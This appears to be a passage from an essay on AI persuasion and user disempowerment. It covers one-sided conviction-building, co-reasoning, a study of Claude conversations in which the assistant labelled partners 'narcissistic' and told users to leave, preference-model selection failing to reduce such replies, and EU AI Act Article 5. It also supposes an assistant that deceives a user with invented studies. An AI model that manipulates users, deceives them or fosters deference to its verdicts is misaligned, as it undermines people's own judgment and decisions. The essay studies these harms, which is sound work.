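Persuasion is harder to defend when someone asks for a conviction rather than an argument. Suppose a man thinks his job is pointless but needs the salary, and asks an assistant to convince him that the work is worthwhile. Every evening it gives him the best case it can find, and after a year he believes it. He knows how this happened and approves of it, but the assistant argued for one conclusion from the start. The tests conflict, and nothing in them settles which should prevail. People do something similar without AI when they reread scripture to strengthen a weakening faith. It seems reasonable to accept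 the conviction as his own if he can still see what is wrong with the job and would leave it for a better one.

Lang discusses a related difficulty, the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that helps someone become the person he wants to be must either hold him to the values he began with or follow them as they change. Lang's answer is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser confronts the user with gaps between his stated values, his aspirations and his behaviour. If he wants to abandon an ambition, it asks whether he has really changed his mind or is only finding the ambition hard to pursue. Koralus also wants AI systems to ask Socratic questions, so that people's judgments remain their own. Questions leave more of the thinking to the user than a speech would, but whoever chooses them still has some influence over the answers.

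### Asking an AI for verdicts

Sharma and colleagues analysed a week of conversations with Claude from December 2025 and found that many people who let an AI judge for them had asked it to. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest for three kinds of risk, from none to severe. On a set of conversations that people had also rated, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings.

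The researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom reveals what a user really values. They looked separately for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
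| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves decisions in many areas of life to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

The value judgments are closest to Vera's case. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users they had to leave. Users repeatedly asked whether they were in the right, accepted the answers without reasoning for themselves, and in some cases decided to end relationships on that basis. Across the conversations with this kind of risk, almost all users asked for such verdicts and few disputed them.

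A reason gives a person much more to judge with than a verdict does. If an assistant tells a woman that her husband is a narcissist, she can only accept or reject the label, so the assistant is encouraging her to defer to it, even if the label is correct. If it instead points out that in her own account he changed the subject each time she had good news, she can ask herself whether that is true and how much it matters.

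The researchers found no sign of distorted value judgments, even though users were ending relationships on Claude's word. But their method could detect a distortion only if the user recognised it in the same conversation. Some of these users may have had excellent reasons to leave and needed only encouragement, while others may have adopted a view of their partner that they would later reject. It is impossible to tell from the transcripts which users were which, and Claude had heard only one side of the story.

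Users gave risky conversations above-average approval, but this is very weak evidence of endorsement. A thumbs-up is a judgment about the conversation, and users give it before they have lived with the result, often while relieved to hear that they are right. Users who had adopted false beliefs also tended to approve, presumably because they still held those beliefs. Approval in the moment therefore cannot show that a conviction is someone's own, though later regret is some evidence that it was not.

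Training on such approval may not remove the problem. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. They selected the replies preferred by a model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the rest.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others. A second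 ban, which also requires significant harm, covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

An assistant that gave Vera honest arguments would break neither rule, since it would not impair her ability to decide. Suppose it deceived her into staying in town by inventing studies about solitude, and she now has three close friends. The assistant has used a deceptive technique, impaired her judgment and changed her decision, but it has not clearly harmed her. If she has come to value her friends, both Arneson and Dworkin would say that the friendships benefit her, and a regulator who agreed with either would struggle to find significant harm.

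Even if she never comes to value her friends, losing the life she wanted may not count as significant harm. The Act's preamble explains the term mainly in terms of physical health, psychological health and financial interests, and Vera may be healthy and solvent. Her lawyers could reply that the preamble also condemns techniques that undermine autonomy and free choice, so losing control of a major decision should count as harm. But the ban already requires an impaired decision, so the separate condition about harm would be redundant if that impairment were harm enough.

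The condition may spare regulators from having to investigate every misleading advertisement that an AI system writes, but it also means that the ban may not cover a company that manipulates people for their own good and is right about what is good for them. EU consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm, but it mainly protects people's decisions as consumers, not personal decisions such as whether to have friends.
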